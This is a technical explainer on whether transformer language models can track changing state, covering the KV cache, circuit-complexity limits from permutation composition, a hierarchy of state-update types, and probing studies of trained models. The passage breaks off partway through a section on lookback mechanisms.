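# Whether transformers can track changing state, and designs that give them writable memory

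## What is state, and what can a transformer change while it runs?

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, the programs that run chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. The main earlier design for language, the recurrent neural network, read a text one word at a time and carried forward a fixed-size summary that it revised at every word. A transformer instead keeps a record of everything it has read and looks back into that record as it runs. This design makes transformers very good at retrieving details from far back in a text, and easier to train on large amounts of text than recurrent networks.

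A transformer adds to its record as it runs but never alters it. Some researchers argue that this makes it bad at tracking situations that change, such as the value of a variable while a program runs, the position on a chessboard, or the condition of a codebase during a long series of edits. Others point out that the record leaves nothing out, so it always contains enough information to work out the current situation.

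### Tokens, layers and the cache

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position, a layer first gathers information from that position and earlier ones, an operation called attention. A small feedforward network in the layer then transforms the result at each position separately.

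For attention the layer computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. For position $t$, with keys of length $d$:

$$r_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

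The sum stops at $t$ because language models are causal, meaning no position can attend to a later one. Later text therefore cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software that runs the model can store them for reuse. This store, called the KV cache, holds a key and a value for every token at every layer.

To generate text, the model runs once through its layers (one pass) and produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token and appends it to the input. The model then processes the new token, using the cache for all earlier tokens.

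The main restriction in this arrangement is that attention carries a layer's results only to the layers above it. Each layer computes its own keys and values from the output of the layer below, so a result that layer 20 computes at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 21 upward. The blog essay *information flow in transformers* compares this to a program in which each segment of code can access only part of the memory, so a stored value is not available to all the code that runs afterwards. The model can get around the restriction by emitting the result as a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it. Written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer, works this way.

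### Following a change and looking something up

The state of a thing is its current condition, and state tracking means working out the current state from a starting state and a sequence of updates. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, write this as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the new input, and $f$ is the rule that combines the input with the old state. They distinguish it from lookup, or recall, which means fetching something that appears unchanged earlier in the input. This short program needs only recall:

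```
ages = [31, 45, 28]
print(ages[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so the answer is 45, and 45 stands in the text. Ten thousand lines between the list and the question would not change that. The next program is only a little longer:

```
a = 3
b = 7
c = 5
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
a = b
print(c)
```

The variables a, b and c start as 3, 7 and 5. The first swap makes them 7, 3, 5, the second makes them 7, 5, 3, and the last assignment makes them 5, 5, 3, so the program prints 3. The only line that directly gives c a number gives it 5, so finding the answer requires tracking the state through both swaps or following the 3 through them.

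Plain reassignment falls in between. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 9, the answer to "what is x?" is in the text, and the reader only has to pick the most recent value. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tests these cases separately. In one test, the input sets a single value and follows it with up to 256 updates that do nothing, so the model only has to carry the value along. In another, the input makes sixteen assignments to between one and eight registers, and the model has to give the latest value in one of them. Neither test includes swaps, where each update depends on the result of the one before.

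Much of the transformer's success comes from turning problems of state into problems of recall. Mozer and colleagues give the example of the latch problem from the 1990s, in which a network had to remember one bit from early in a sequence across a long gap. The problem was so hard for recurrent networks that it helped motivate a new kind, the LSTM. It is trivial for a transformer because the bit is still in the record. A state can also be split into parts. If a story moves two characters around independently, the model can follow each one separately, and the last mention of each may be all it needs.

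### What stays fixed during a run

While a transformer runs, the text gets longer and the cache grows with it. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, don't change, and neither do the entries already in the cache. When the model reads an instruction to swap two variables, it adds new entries for the instruction's tokens rather than exchanging the stored values.

*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) examines what those new entries contain. The researchers gave small open models a description of several boxes and their contents, followed by an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They then hid the descriptions, so that a model could answer only from the entries for the swap. The unmodified models named the right item in at most 6% of cases. Training only the part of the computation that reads the cache, while leaving the cache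 itself unchanged, raised accuracy to between 75% and 100%. So the swap had left information about its result in the cache, but the released models made almost no use of it.

In a companion experiment with short programs, the cache entries for an operation worked mostly as a pointer to an earlier line. The researchers took the entries for the line `a = c + 1` from one run and put them into a run whose line was `a = b + 1`. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B then gave the value of c plus one in 64% of cases, against under 1% without the swap. It never did so when the researchers hid the line that set c. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and have one to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

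"Fixed" here means that the model does not change existing entries in its own cache. An outside program can edit them, since the cache is ordinary computer memory, but editing one entry does not update the state because later entries already depend on the old one. *PatchKV* (2026), a method for repairing caches after someone edits a prompt, addresses this problem. Replacing a passage can change the correct keys and values of every token after it. A simple formula corrects the keys for their shifted positions, but it cannot reconstruct what they would have contained under the new text. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports the same obstacle for agents whose data change mid-task. Overwriting a single field in the cache fails, and the model's answers recover only as one also patches the tokens that follow the field.

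The order of the input therefore matters, since later information cannot change how a model processed what came earlier. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) quantifies this for a processor that reads its input once and must apply a long series of updates to a starting state with $|S|$ possible values. If the starting state comes first, the processor only needs to store the current state, which takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits. If the starting state comes last, the processor must track the result for every possible start, which takes $|S| \log_2 |S|$ bits in the worst case. With 1,024 possible values, the two orders require 10 bits and 10,240 bits.

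Zou and Tang use this to motivate an experiment, not as a literal model of long documents. They had three large models answer questions about very long inputs, collected the models' written reasoning, and ran each model again with that reasoning placed either before or after the input. The models scored higher with the reasoning before the input in 26 of 27 comparisons. On GraphWalks Parents, where the model must find the nodes that point to a given node in a list of connections, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% exactly right on the first attempt, 43.0% with the reasoning placed after the list, and 81.8% with it placed before.

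The reasoning may have contained answers from the first attempt, but that cannot explain the gap between 43.0% and 81.8%, because both arrangements included the same text. The gap is more likely due to the question always coming at the end. The model first reads the list without knowing the target, unless the reasoning comes before the list and supplies it. This is good evidence that the information available to a model when it forms its stored entries matters. It is weaker evidence about state tracking, because the list of connections does not change.

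### Attention as a write-once memory

Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, compare transformers to an earlier kind of network whose recurrent controller learns to read, erase and rewrite an external memory. They remove the controller's recurrent state and every operation that erases or modifies memory. The remaining memory gains one row per token, never changes a row, and returns a weighted average of rows. They argue that this is exactly a transformer's attention layer.

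Tang and Xie's proof needs a correction because it scores each token's key against the stored *values*, whereas attention, as their background section correctly states, scores the current query against the stored *keys*. The equivalence holds for a memory whose rows are key-value pairs. Each token writes one pair $(k_t, v_t)$, and a read matches $q_t$ against all the keys and averages the values with the resulting weights, which is the formula given earlier. In that form the theorem nearly restates the definition of attention, and it is useful mainly for showing what attention lacks. Tang and Xie note that a full neural computer can choose when and where to write, and can erase or reuse a location. An attention layer lacks this mutable state, meaning a store whose entries can be overwritten so that a read returns the present value.

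A write-once memory can still hold a changing state by storing each new version as a separate entry, provided that each entry can be computed from the one before. A shopkeeper who writes each day's closing balance on a new line can likewise find the current balance on the last line. In a transformer, the number of layers limits this step-by-step computation. If layer 5 computes the state at one token, the next token can read it no earlier than layer 6, and the token after that can read the updated state no earlier than layer 7. Mozer and colleagues base their argument on this limit, since each update moves the state to a higher layer until none remain. However, many kinds of update can be combined in groups instead of one at a time, which needs far fewer layers, so a model may be able to follow more updates than it has layers.

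In a 2025 forum discussion, the programmer Taylor G. Lunt and commenters disagreed about whether the KV cache counts as state. Lunt's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argued that language models would soon plateau, partly because a model's intermediate states, its "working memory", are "completely wiped" after each token. Commenters objected that the cache keeps those states and that every later token can read them. Lunt answered that the cache is only an optimization, since one could throw it away and recompute it from the text. That is true, but recomputing gives the same entries back, so it does not support the claim that the states are wiped.

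The exchange eventually led to a better objection, that each token can use the previous token's result only one layer later, so longer chains need deeper networks. Mozer and colleagues made this argument the following year.

The cache is a state under the bare definition, because each new cache is a function of the old cache and the new token. The update function is "append". Zou and Tang similarly observe that a transformer with a finite context and finite precision is a state-update system like any other. The disagreement is therefore better described as one about the state of the *task*. The cache always contains enough information to determine the current value of c, but it may not contain that value itself in a layer where the model can use it.

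### Three strengths of the claim

People mean at least three different things when they say transformers have a problem with state, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

Mozer and colleagues argue that a network of fixed depth cannot follow an arbitrary update rule indefinitely within its layers. They hold that doing so requires a computation that cannot run in parallel across the sequence during training. This is narrower than the claim that transformers cannot track state at all, because it concerns only arbitrary rules and unlimited length. They also accept that written reasoning gives a model more power.

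In June 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a much broader claim in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He argued that language models never build proper world models, by which he means persistent, updatable internal representations of some part of the world. His main example is chess, where the board after each move depends only on the board before it and the move. He cites the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who provoked illegal moves from OpenAI's o3 after as few as four moves. These errors show that models of the time played unreliably, but they are ambiguous as evidence about state. In one example, o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was pinned against its king, and a player who knows where every piece is can still make that mistake by misapplying the rules.

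A more modest claim is that transformers do track state, but unreliably or inefficiently. Most of Mozer and colleagues' examples support this claim. They asked Gemini 3 in its fast mode to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. It answered "lower" to 60 and later "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model could have played well without a secret number by keeping each answer consistent with the range its earlier answers allowed.

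In its thinking mode, the model wrote that it had chosen 42, then answered "lower" when the guess was 42. The failure is striking, but it is an odd example of a limit on state tracking, because the number never changed and, as they note, was part of the input, so the model only had to recall it. They also say that the example dates from about 2020 and that developers may have trained some models to handle it.

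A dialogue in which Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank fits Mozer and colleagues' argument better. Gemini 2.5 Flash first treated the bank as a riverside and then, when asked about a cash machine, as a financial institution. Earlier work on a smaller model found that the intended meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear only in the deeper layers. The shallow layers of later tokens therefore cannot use that meaning. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

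They object that written reasoning uses tokens and context for bookkeeping. They find it reasonable to talk oneself through a calculus problem, but "a bit weird" to keep reminding oneself how two characters in a novel are related.

The third claim is that poor state tracking holds models back on long programming tasks. Its best-known statement is *why llms cant build software*, which Conrad Irwin wrote for the code-editor company Zed in August 2025. Irwin argued that good engineers keep one mental model of what the code should do and another of what it does, and work to close the gap between them. He wrote that language models "cannot maintain clear mental models", so they assume that their code works and, when a test fails, guess whether the code or the test is at fault. Jim Nielsen took up this contrast in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything*, arguing that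 people keep adding context for a language model, whereas a person solving a problem revises and simplifies a mental model until the solution appears.

Researchers describe something similar in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* that an agent's record of hundreds of actions does not show which observations still describe the current code. *StateHarness* (2026) adds that an agent without a lasting view of the project may repeatedly rebuild the same understanding from the raw code and lose track of what a local edit affects elsewhere.

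Irwin attributed the trouble to models missing what the context leaves out, favoring recent text and making up details, and qualified the verdict with "at least for now". A later post, Zed's *on programming with agents*, reports that more of the company's team now works with agents every day, though it still advises programmers to stay involved and review every line. Wang and colleagues and *StateHarness* propose to fix the record that the agent works from, without changing the model. Neither Irwin nor these two papers trace the trouble to the layers of a transformer. To show that the write-once cache causes software projects to fail, one would need evidence that the failures come from the architecture and that better records and tools do not remove them.

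## What can a transformer compute in one pass?

Mozer and colleagues describe a transformer running out of layers because each update moves the state up one layer. This does not prove a limit, because a transformer might compute the state another way. A proof has to cover everything that a transformer of fixed depth could compute, whatever its weights. Researchers have built one using circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many logic gates a problem requires and how many of them must act one after another. Their proof depends on a conjecture that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

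### Two classes of circuits

A circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a perfectly parallel machine would need. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so handling all lengths requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$.

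The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. Threshold gates let a circuit count. Suppose a light starts off, and a text lists moments at which someone either flips the switch or leaves it alone, then asks whether the light is on at the end. One row of threshold gates checks whether there was at least one flip, at least two, and so on. Three more rows (NOT, AND, OR) then work out whether the number of flips is odd, which means the light is on. Four rows are enough for a list of any length, even though the state may change at every step.

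In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of rows. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 is that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

### Why shuffling five objects is hard

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* how this conjecture limits transformers. They start from a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that every transformer with a fixed number of layers lies in TC0, as long as the numbers inside it have at most about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. Attention adds up contributions from as many as $n$ tokens, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. The remaining steps, such as multiplying two numbers or taking an exponential, involve only a few short numbers at a time, so a circuit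 can look up the result in a table. A number with $c \log_2 n$ bits has $n^c$ possible values, so the table's size is polynomial in $n$. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and a fixed number of layers still has constant depth.

Permutation composition is the problem of finding the final order of a few objects after a sequence of swaps or larger shuffles. David Barrington proved in 1989 that for five objects this problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it lies in NC1 and a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into it.

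Shuffling objects can stand in for every other problem in the class because shuffles can carry out logical operations. Take two shuffles, A and B, and perform A, then B, then undo A, then undo B. If either one is "do nothing", the other cancels with its reversal, and the objects return to their original order. If both are real shuffles, the objects can end up in a new order. For example, with three objects x y z, let A swap the first two places and B the last two. The four steps give y x z, y z x, z y x and finally z x y. So if a real shuffle stands for "true" and doing nothing stands for "false", the sequence computes AND.

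Building a whole formula requires feeding the outcome of one such gate into another. This fails with four objects or fewer, because after at most three levels of nesting the objects always return to their original order. With five objects, one can choose A and B so that the outcome is again a shuffle of the same type, and the nesting can then go on without limit. A formula with $d$ levels of gates becomes at most $4^d$ shuffles. For NC1, $d$ is at most $c \log_2 n$, so there are at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$.

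If a transformer of fixed depth could compose sequences of every length of permutations of five objects, the problem would be in TC0. Through the translation, all of NC1 would then be in TC0, so the two classes would be equal. Therefore, if the classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth solves the problem at every length.

The theorem concerns solving the problem at every length. For any particular maximum length, a large enough transformer can solve it, and the theorem does not give a number of swaps at which a given model must fail. It cannot explain the illegal chess moves that Marcus cites, some of which came after only four moves.

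### Is the conjecture still unproved?

AI systems have recently settled several famous problems in theoretical computer science, so the status of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ needs checking in late 2026. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which relies on the conjecture, described it as widely believed but unproven. In March, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) still dealt with circuits that have just two layers of threshold gates, for which the best earlier results ruled out only those with fewer than about $n^2$ gates. Separating TC0 from NC1 requires ruling out circuits of every polynomial size at every fixed depth.

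The separation TC0 ≠ NC1 appears to be unproven as of early December 2026, so the limit on transformers remains conditional on that separation. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October, and none of their titles concerns TC0 ≠ NC1. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes.

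A disproof would not necessarily mean that transformers can track state in one pass, though. TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can compute, and its circuits may grow with the input in ways that a model with fixed weights cannot copy.

### Code, coins and chess

Merrill and colleagues show that several familiar tasks contain permutation composition. For code, they use a list and a line that exchanges two entries:

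```
x = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]
```

A program can contain any number of these swaps, and finding where the 1 ends up means following one object through all of them. A model that evaluated every such program correctly would therefore solve the five-object problem. The same problem arises in a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and pairs of them keep trading coins.

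Merrill and colleagues use a more complicated construction for chess. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8, and give twelve moves that swap the pieces on a8 and c8. Black makes six of the moves, while the white king steps back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap other pairs, so a long enough list of legal moves can encode any sequence of swaps. The rook is then back on a8 exactly when the first object is back in its place. The construction leaves out the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

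The result depends on the notation and holds when each chess move gives only its starting and target squares, as in a8a7. Standard notation also names the piece, as in Ra7, and Merrill and colleagues note that this may make tracking easier. The model can then often look up the last piece to arrive on a square instead of tracking the state of the board.

These reductions prove that code evaluation and chess contain hard cases, but they don't show how often such cases occur. Few ordinary programs shuffle five values thousands of times without ever replacing one with a new value.

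### Merging updates in pairs

Swaps are much easier to track than the one-layer-per-update picture implies because composition is associative, meaning that $(p \circ q) \circ r = p \circ (q \circ r)$. The swaps must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so one can combine the third swap with the fourth before knowing what the first two did.

We can write a shuffle of objects in five places, numbered 1 to 5, as five digits. The digit for each place tells where the object now there came from, so swapping places 1 and 2 is 21345. Suppose the input contains eight swaps, in this order: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5. Merging neighbors gives the following.

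| Stage | Shuffles that remain |
|---|---|
| Input | 21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 32145, 15342, 42315, 12543 |
| After round 1 | 23145, 12453, 35142, 42513 |
| After round 2 | 23451, 45231 |
| After round 3 | 51342 |

In the last merge, the second shuffle begins with 4, so the object that ends in place 1 is the one the first shuffle left in place 4. That is object 5, so the result begins with 5. Objects that start in the order A, B, C, D, E finish as E, A, C, D, B, the same order the eight swaps give when done one at a time. The seven merges fit into three rounds because merges in the same round don't depend on each other.

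A transformer could do a round by using attention to fetch the neighboring shuffle and a feedforward network to look up the combination. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so the lookup table needs 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. If each position fetches from 1 place back, then 2, then 4, then 8, the number of updates it covers doubles each round, and every token ends up with the state at its own point in the text.

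Processing $n$ updates takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. Fifteen rounds cover $2^{15}$ = 32,768 updates and sixteen cover 65,536, so 64,000 updates take sixteen rounds. Processing one update per layer would take 64,000 layers. Large models have several dozen layers, which is enough for sixteen rounds even if each takes two layers. The number of rounds rises by one whenever the length doubles, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few, which agrees with the theorem.

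A merged update must record the outcome for every possible starting state, so it takes more bits to describe as the state grows. For reorderings of five objects, naming one of 120 orders is enough, but an arbitrary update can take $|S| \log_2 |S|$ bits, as in Zou and Tang's case where the starting state comes last. Mozer and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the state is large and the updates have no structure that shortens their description.

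### Four levels of state tracking

Permutation composition is the hardest kind of state tracking over a finite set of states, and many everyday updates are simpler. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state updates into four levels. Each level in this table includes the ones above it.

| Level | One line of code | What an update can do |
|---|---|---|
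| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | Set a constant once, for good |
| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Replace a value with a new one given in the text |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | Change a value by an amount that adds to the old one |
| General finite | `x = y`, or `x, y = y, x` | Move values between variables |

The hierarchy comes from algebra. A finite set of updates forms a monoid if it has an associative rule for combining two updates into one and includes an update that does nothing. Tracking the state means combining a whole sequence of updates into one. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite monoid can be built from a few types of simple parts, arranged in order so that each part's behavior may depend on the states of the parts before it. The hardest type of part a system needs determines its level in the hierarchy.

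The formal definitions say something intuitive about repetition and return. In an aperiodic system, every update $x$ has some number $n$ with $x^n = x^{n+1}$, so repeating it eventually stops having any effect. Setting x to 4 twice is the same as setting it once. Flipping a light switch violates this, because the light never settles. An r-trivial system is stricter: if $xM = yM$, where $xM$ is everything reachable from $x$ by further updates, then $x = y$. Once such a system leaves a condition, it cannot come back. The soluble level allows cycles, as on a clock, but only cycles that one can break down into counting steps. (The paper makes `x = x + 5` finite by having the total wrap around at a maximum.)

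A plain copy belongs to the top level because copies can swap x and y with the help of a spare variable t, by saving x in t, copying y into x, and then copying t into y. The level also depends on the number of objects. Shuffles of four or fewer objects are soluble, for the same reason that Barrington's nesting fails on them, so the short program in the previous section, which swapped values among a, b and c, is soluble too. Swapping reaches the level at which the TC0 argument applies only when there are five or more objects.

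The paper also measured how real code relates to these levels, using CruxEval, a test set of short Python functions. For each function, the researchers counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output, a number called sensitivity. The functions clustered at very low and very high values. The researchers take this as a sign that general finite state tracking matters for understanding code, but the measurement supports a weaker claim. High sensitivity separates systems with cycles from those without, but it doesn't separate soluble systems from general ones. For example, a function that sums a list is highly sensitive because every entry affects the total, but it only requires addition.

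### How precision moves a transformer between levels

A transformer's place in the hierarchy depends on how many bits its internal numbers have. The simplest case is fixed precision, where the number of bits doesn't grow with the input. According to earlier results that the paper draws on, such transformers are exactly at the r-trivial level. One attention head can check whether any earlier token set a given constant, at any input length, because it doesn't need to count tokens or know their positions. Finding the latest of several assignments is harder because the head has to rank tokens by position, and a fixed number of bits cannot give a different rank to each of an unlimited number of tokens.

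This placement is sensitive to how the terms are summed. With ordinary left-to-right floating-point addition, the rounded total depends on the order of the terms, which lets a fixed-precision transformer solve some aperiodic problems.

A transformer that keeps fixed precision everywhere except inside the sum that attention computes can handle more than the r-trivial level but still only part of the aperiodic one. This class matches C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use to predict which tasks transformers can carry over to longer inputs. The paper also proves that any aperiodic system can be built by stacking copies of a memory cell that holds the latest of two values. Since these transformers cannot handle every aperiodic system, they cannot implement that cell at every length. In theory, then, they cannot reliably answer even "what was x last set to?" once enough irrelevant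 text can separate the assignment from the question.

With about $\log n$ bits, the model can represent both positions and counts. To find the latest assignment, a head can give every assignment a high score plus a small bonus that increases with position. To handle updates like `x = x + 5`, the model can count how many times each number is added. Suppose the total wraps around at 7 and the updates add 5, 3, 5 and 5. The order doesn't matter, so the model only needs to know that 5 occurred three times and 3 once. The sum is 3 × 5 + 3 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that does this in eight layers for any prime modulus.

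Stacking such parts provably lets transformers with $\log n$ bits solve every soluble problem. Together with the TC0 limit, this means that if TC0 ≠ NC1, these transformers can track a system at every length exactly when it is soluble. The proof uses an idealized form of attention that averages only the best-matching tokens, with equal weight. It is unknown whether the softmax attention of real models, which gives every token some weight, can also solve every soluble problem.

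Real hardware uses fixed number formats, so precision that grows with the input is an idealization. This matters less at practical lengths, because sixteen bits are enough to tell 64,000 positions apart. A 16-bit floating-point number can hold an exact count only up to 2,048, but a model can spread a count over several numbers.

### Why a solution that exists may go unlearned

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, because it only optimizes for predicting the training examples well. Merging in pairs requires each layer to look back exactly the right distance and to store combined shuffles that never appear in the text. If the examples show only the final order, learning one round of merging without the next barely improves the model's predictions. The examples also have a maximum length, and a shortcut that fails on longer sequences fits them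 just as well as a method that works at any length.

The 2026 paper gives a clear example of this gap. Transformers trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments were less accurate on longer sequences, even at the r-trivial level, where a single attention layer can implement the basic part.

Merrill and colleagues had already found something similar in 2024. They compared three problems that each had 60 possible combined updates and differed only in how those updates combine. The first was addition on a clock with 60 positions, the second was a soluble system in which order matters, and the third was the set of shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which is as hard as the full problem. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the five-object problem, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one layer. The transformers also did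 worse than recurrent networks on easier problems, which the later constructions show that an idealized transformer can solve. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Olmo Hybrid* that some newer recurrent layers that train in parallel can also express state tracking that transformers cannot.

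## How do trained transformers keep track of changes?

To find out whether trained transformers merge updates in pairs, researchers inspect the models' internal vectors, mostly using probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the current order of some objects, from a model's vectors at a chosen layer. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the fact, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of the model into another, and check whether the output changes.

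### Two algorithms for shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, so a method that handled one shuffle per layer would fail after about a dozen. The trained models consistently showed signs of one of two other methods.

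The input 213, 132, 231, 321 illustrates both. It describes four shuffles of three objects, and each digit again gives the place an object came from. The *associative algorithm* is the pairwise merging described in the previous section. The first two shuffles combine into 231 and the last two into 132, and these combine into 213, so objects that start in the order A, B, C end in the order B, A, C. Until the last round, a token's vector describes the combined effect of a stretch of shuffles, not the order of the objects at any moment.

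The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the overall shuffle is odd or even, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. Here 213, 132 and 321 take one swap each and 231 takes two, so the sequence contains three odd shuffles and its overall effect is odd. Of the six possible orders, only B A C, A C B and C B A are an odd number of swaps away from A, B, C. Counting odd shuffles therefore rules out half the answers, and it takes a fixed number of layers at any sequence length, like the light switch in the previous section. The model then picks among the remaining orders by merging in rounds. With five objects, parity still leaves 60 of the 120 orders.

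In both kinds of model, the length of the sequences whose final order probes could read grew exponentially with depth, as merging predicts. In the parity models, probes could also read the parity from early layers. At around the second layer of the three-object models, the probe for the final order gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had narrowed six orders to three. Some early attention heads in these models attended almost exclusively to odd shuffles, but Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative models.

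For the patching test, they used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on the altered sequence, restored the original vectors for the first few tokens at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the example above, restoring the first token is enough at the input. After one round of merging, the last token gets the effect of the first two shuffles from the second token, so that token has to be restored too. In the trained models, the number of early tokens they had to restore grew exponentially with depth. The parity models also had a middle region in which restoring the early tokens brought back only part of the answer, because the parity had already reached the last token. This partial recovery disappeared when the two sequences had the same parity.

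Li and colleagues note that a model running either algorithm must show that algorithm's patterns, but that showing them does not prove the model uses exactly those steps. The patterns do suggest that none of the models applied the shuffles one at a time or used the fixed-depth method that exists for three objects.

### Which algorithm a model learns

The associative models generally learned faster and stayed accurate on longer sequences. Both kinds were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. In the parity models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full order did, so the merging that followed the shortcut failed first. When the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages, only the associative models went from 25 shuffles to 50 without trouble.

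Chance and starting weights both influenced which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and the order of the training data could change the result. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity version if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity learned the parity algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, each with its own mix of common shuffles, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of random shuffles had no effect. Training a model on an easy partial answer first can therefore leave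 it with a worse method.

These models had unusually good training data, because every sequence came with 100 correct answers, one after each shuffle. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives evidence that transformers need such dense labels. In one experiment, models trained on transcripts of Python sessions that shuffled five objects and revealed their order after every one, two, four or eight commands. A 280-million-parameter transformer did not learn to track the order, but a recurrent network of the same size did. Ordinary text states the current situation only occasionally, so it gives a model much weaker guidance.

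### Gathering updates when the question arrives

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests released models on short stories in plain English. Each story lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to twelve instructions to put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue it. The main experiments used CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which was trained specifically for the task.

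If a model updated its record of what each box contained while reading, the location of every object should be available at the end. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token gave the right location for fewer than 30% of the objects in the story, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box named by the question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is somewhat inflated because most objects in a story are not in that box. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in it. Similar probes at the instructions, used to detect the updated contents of the box that an instruction had just changed, found only 29% of those contents.

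The model might still apply the relevant instructions one by one across its layers at the last token. If so, the box's older contents should be readable in earlier layers and its newer contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found instead that all versions became readable around the same layers. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel, and only after the text names a box.

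Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from those of Li and colleagues because their instructions name the objects, so the answer always appears somewhere in the text. Training may matter too, since Li and colleagues trained their models to give the current order at every token, whereas a model reading a story about boxes may never be asked about most of them. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work on a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose vectors did contain the state of the board. That model needed the state at every move because it determines which moves are legal. It seems plausible that transformers compute a running state when predicting the next token regularly requires it, and otherwise leave the work until later.

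The models may have stored more than the probes found, because a linear probe can miss information that takes a more complicated form, and the global probes had to recover the whole situation from a single vector. Wu and Shomali's box experiment in the first section supports this possibility. The cache entries for a swap carried information about its result that the released models hardly used.

### How a lookback works

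The last token has to find the right updates among hundreds of others. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama-3-70B does this in stories about two characters. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

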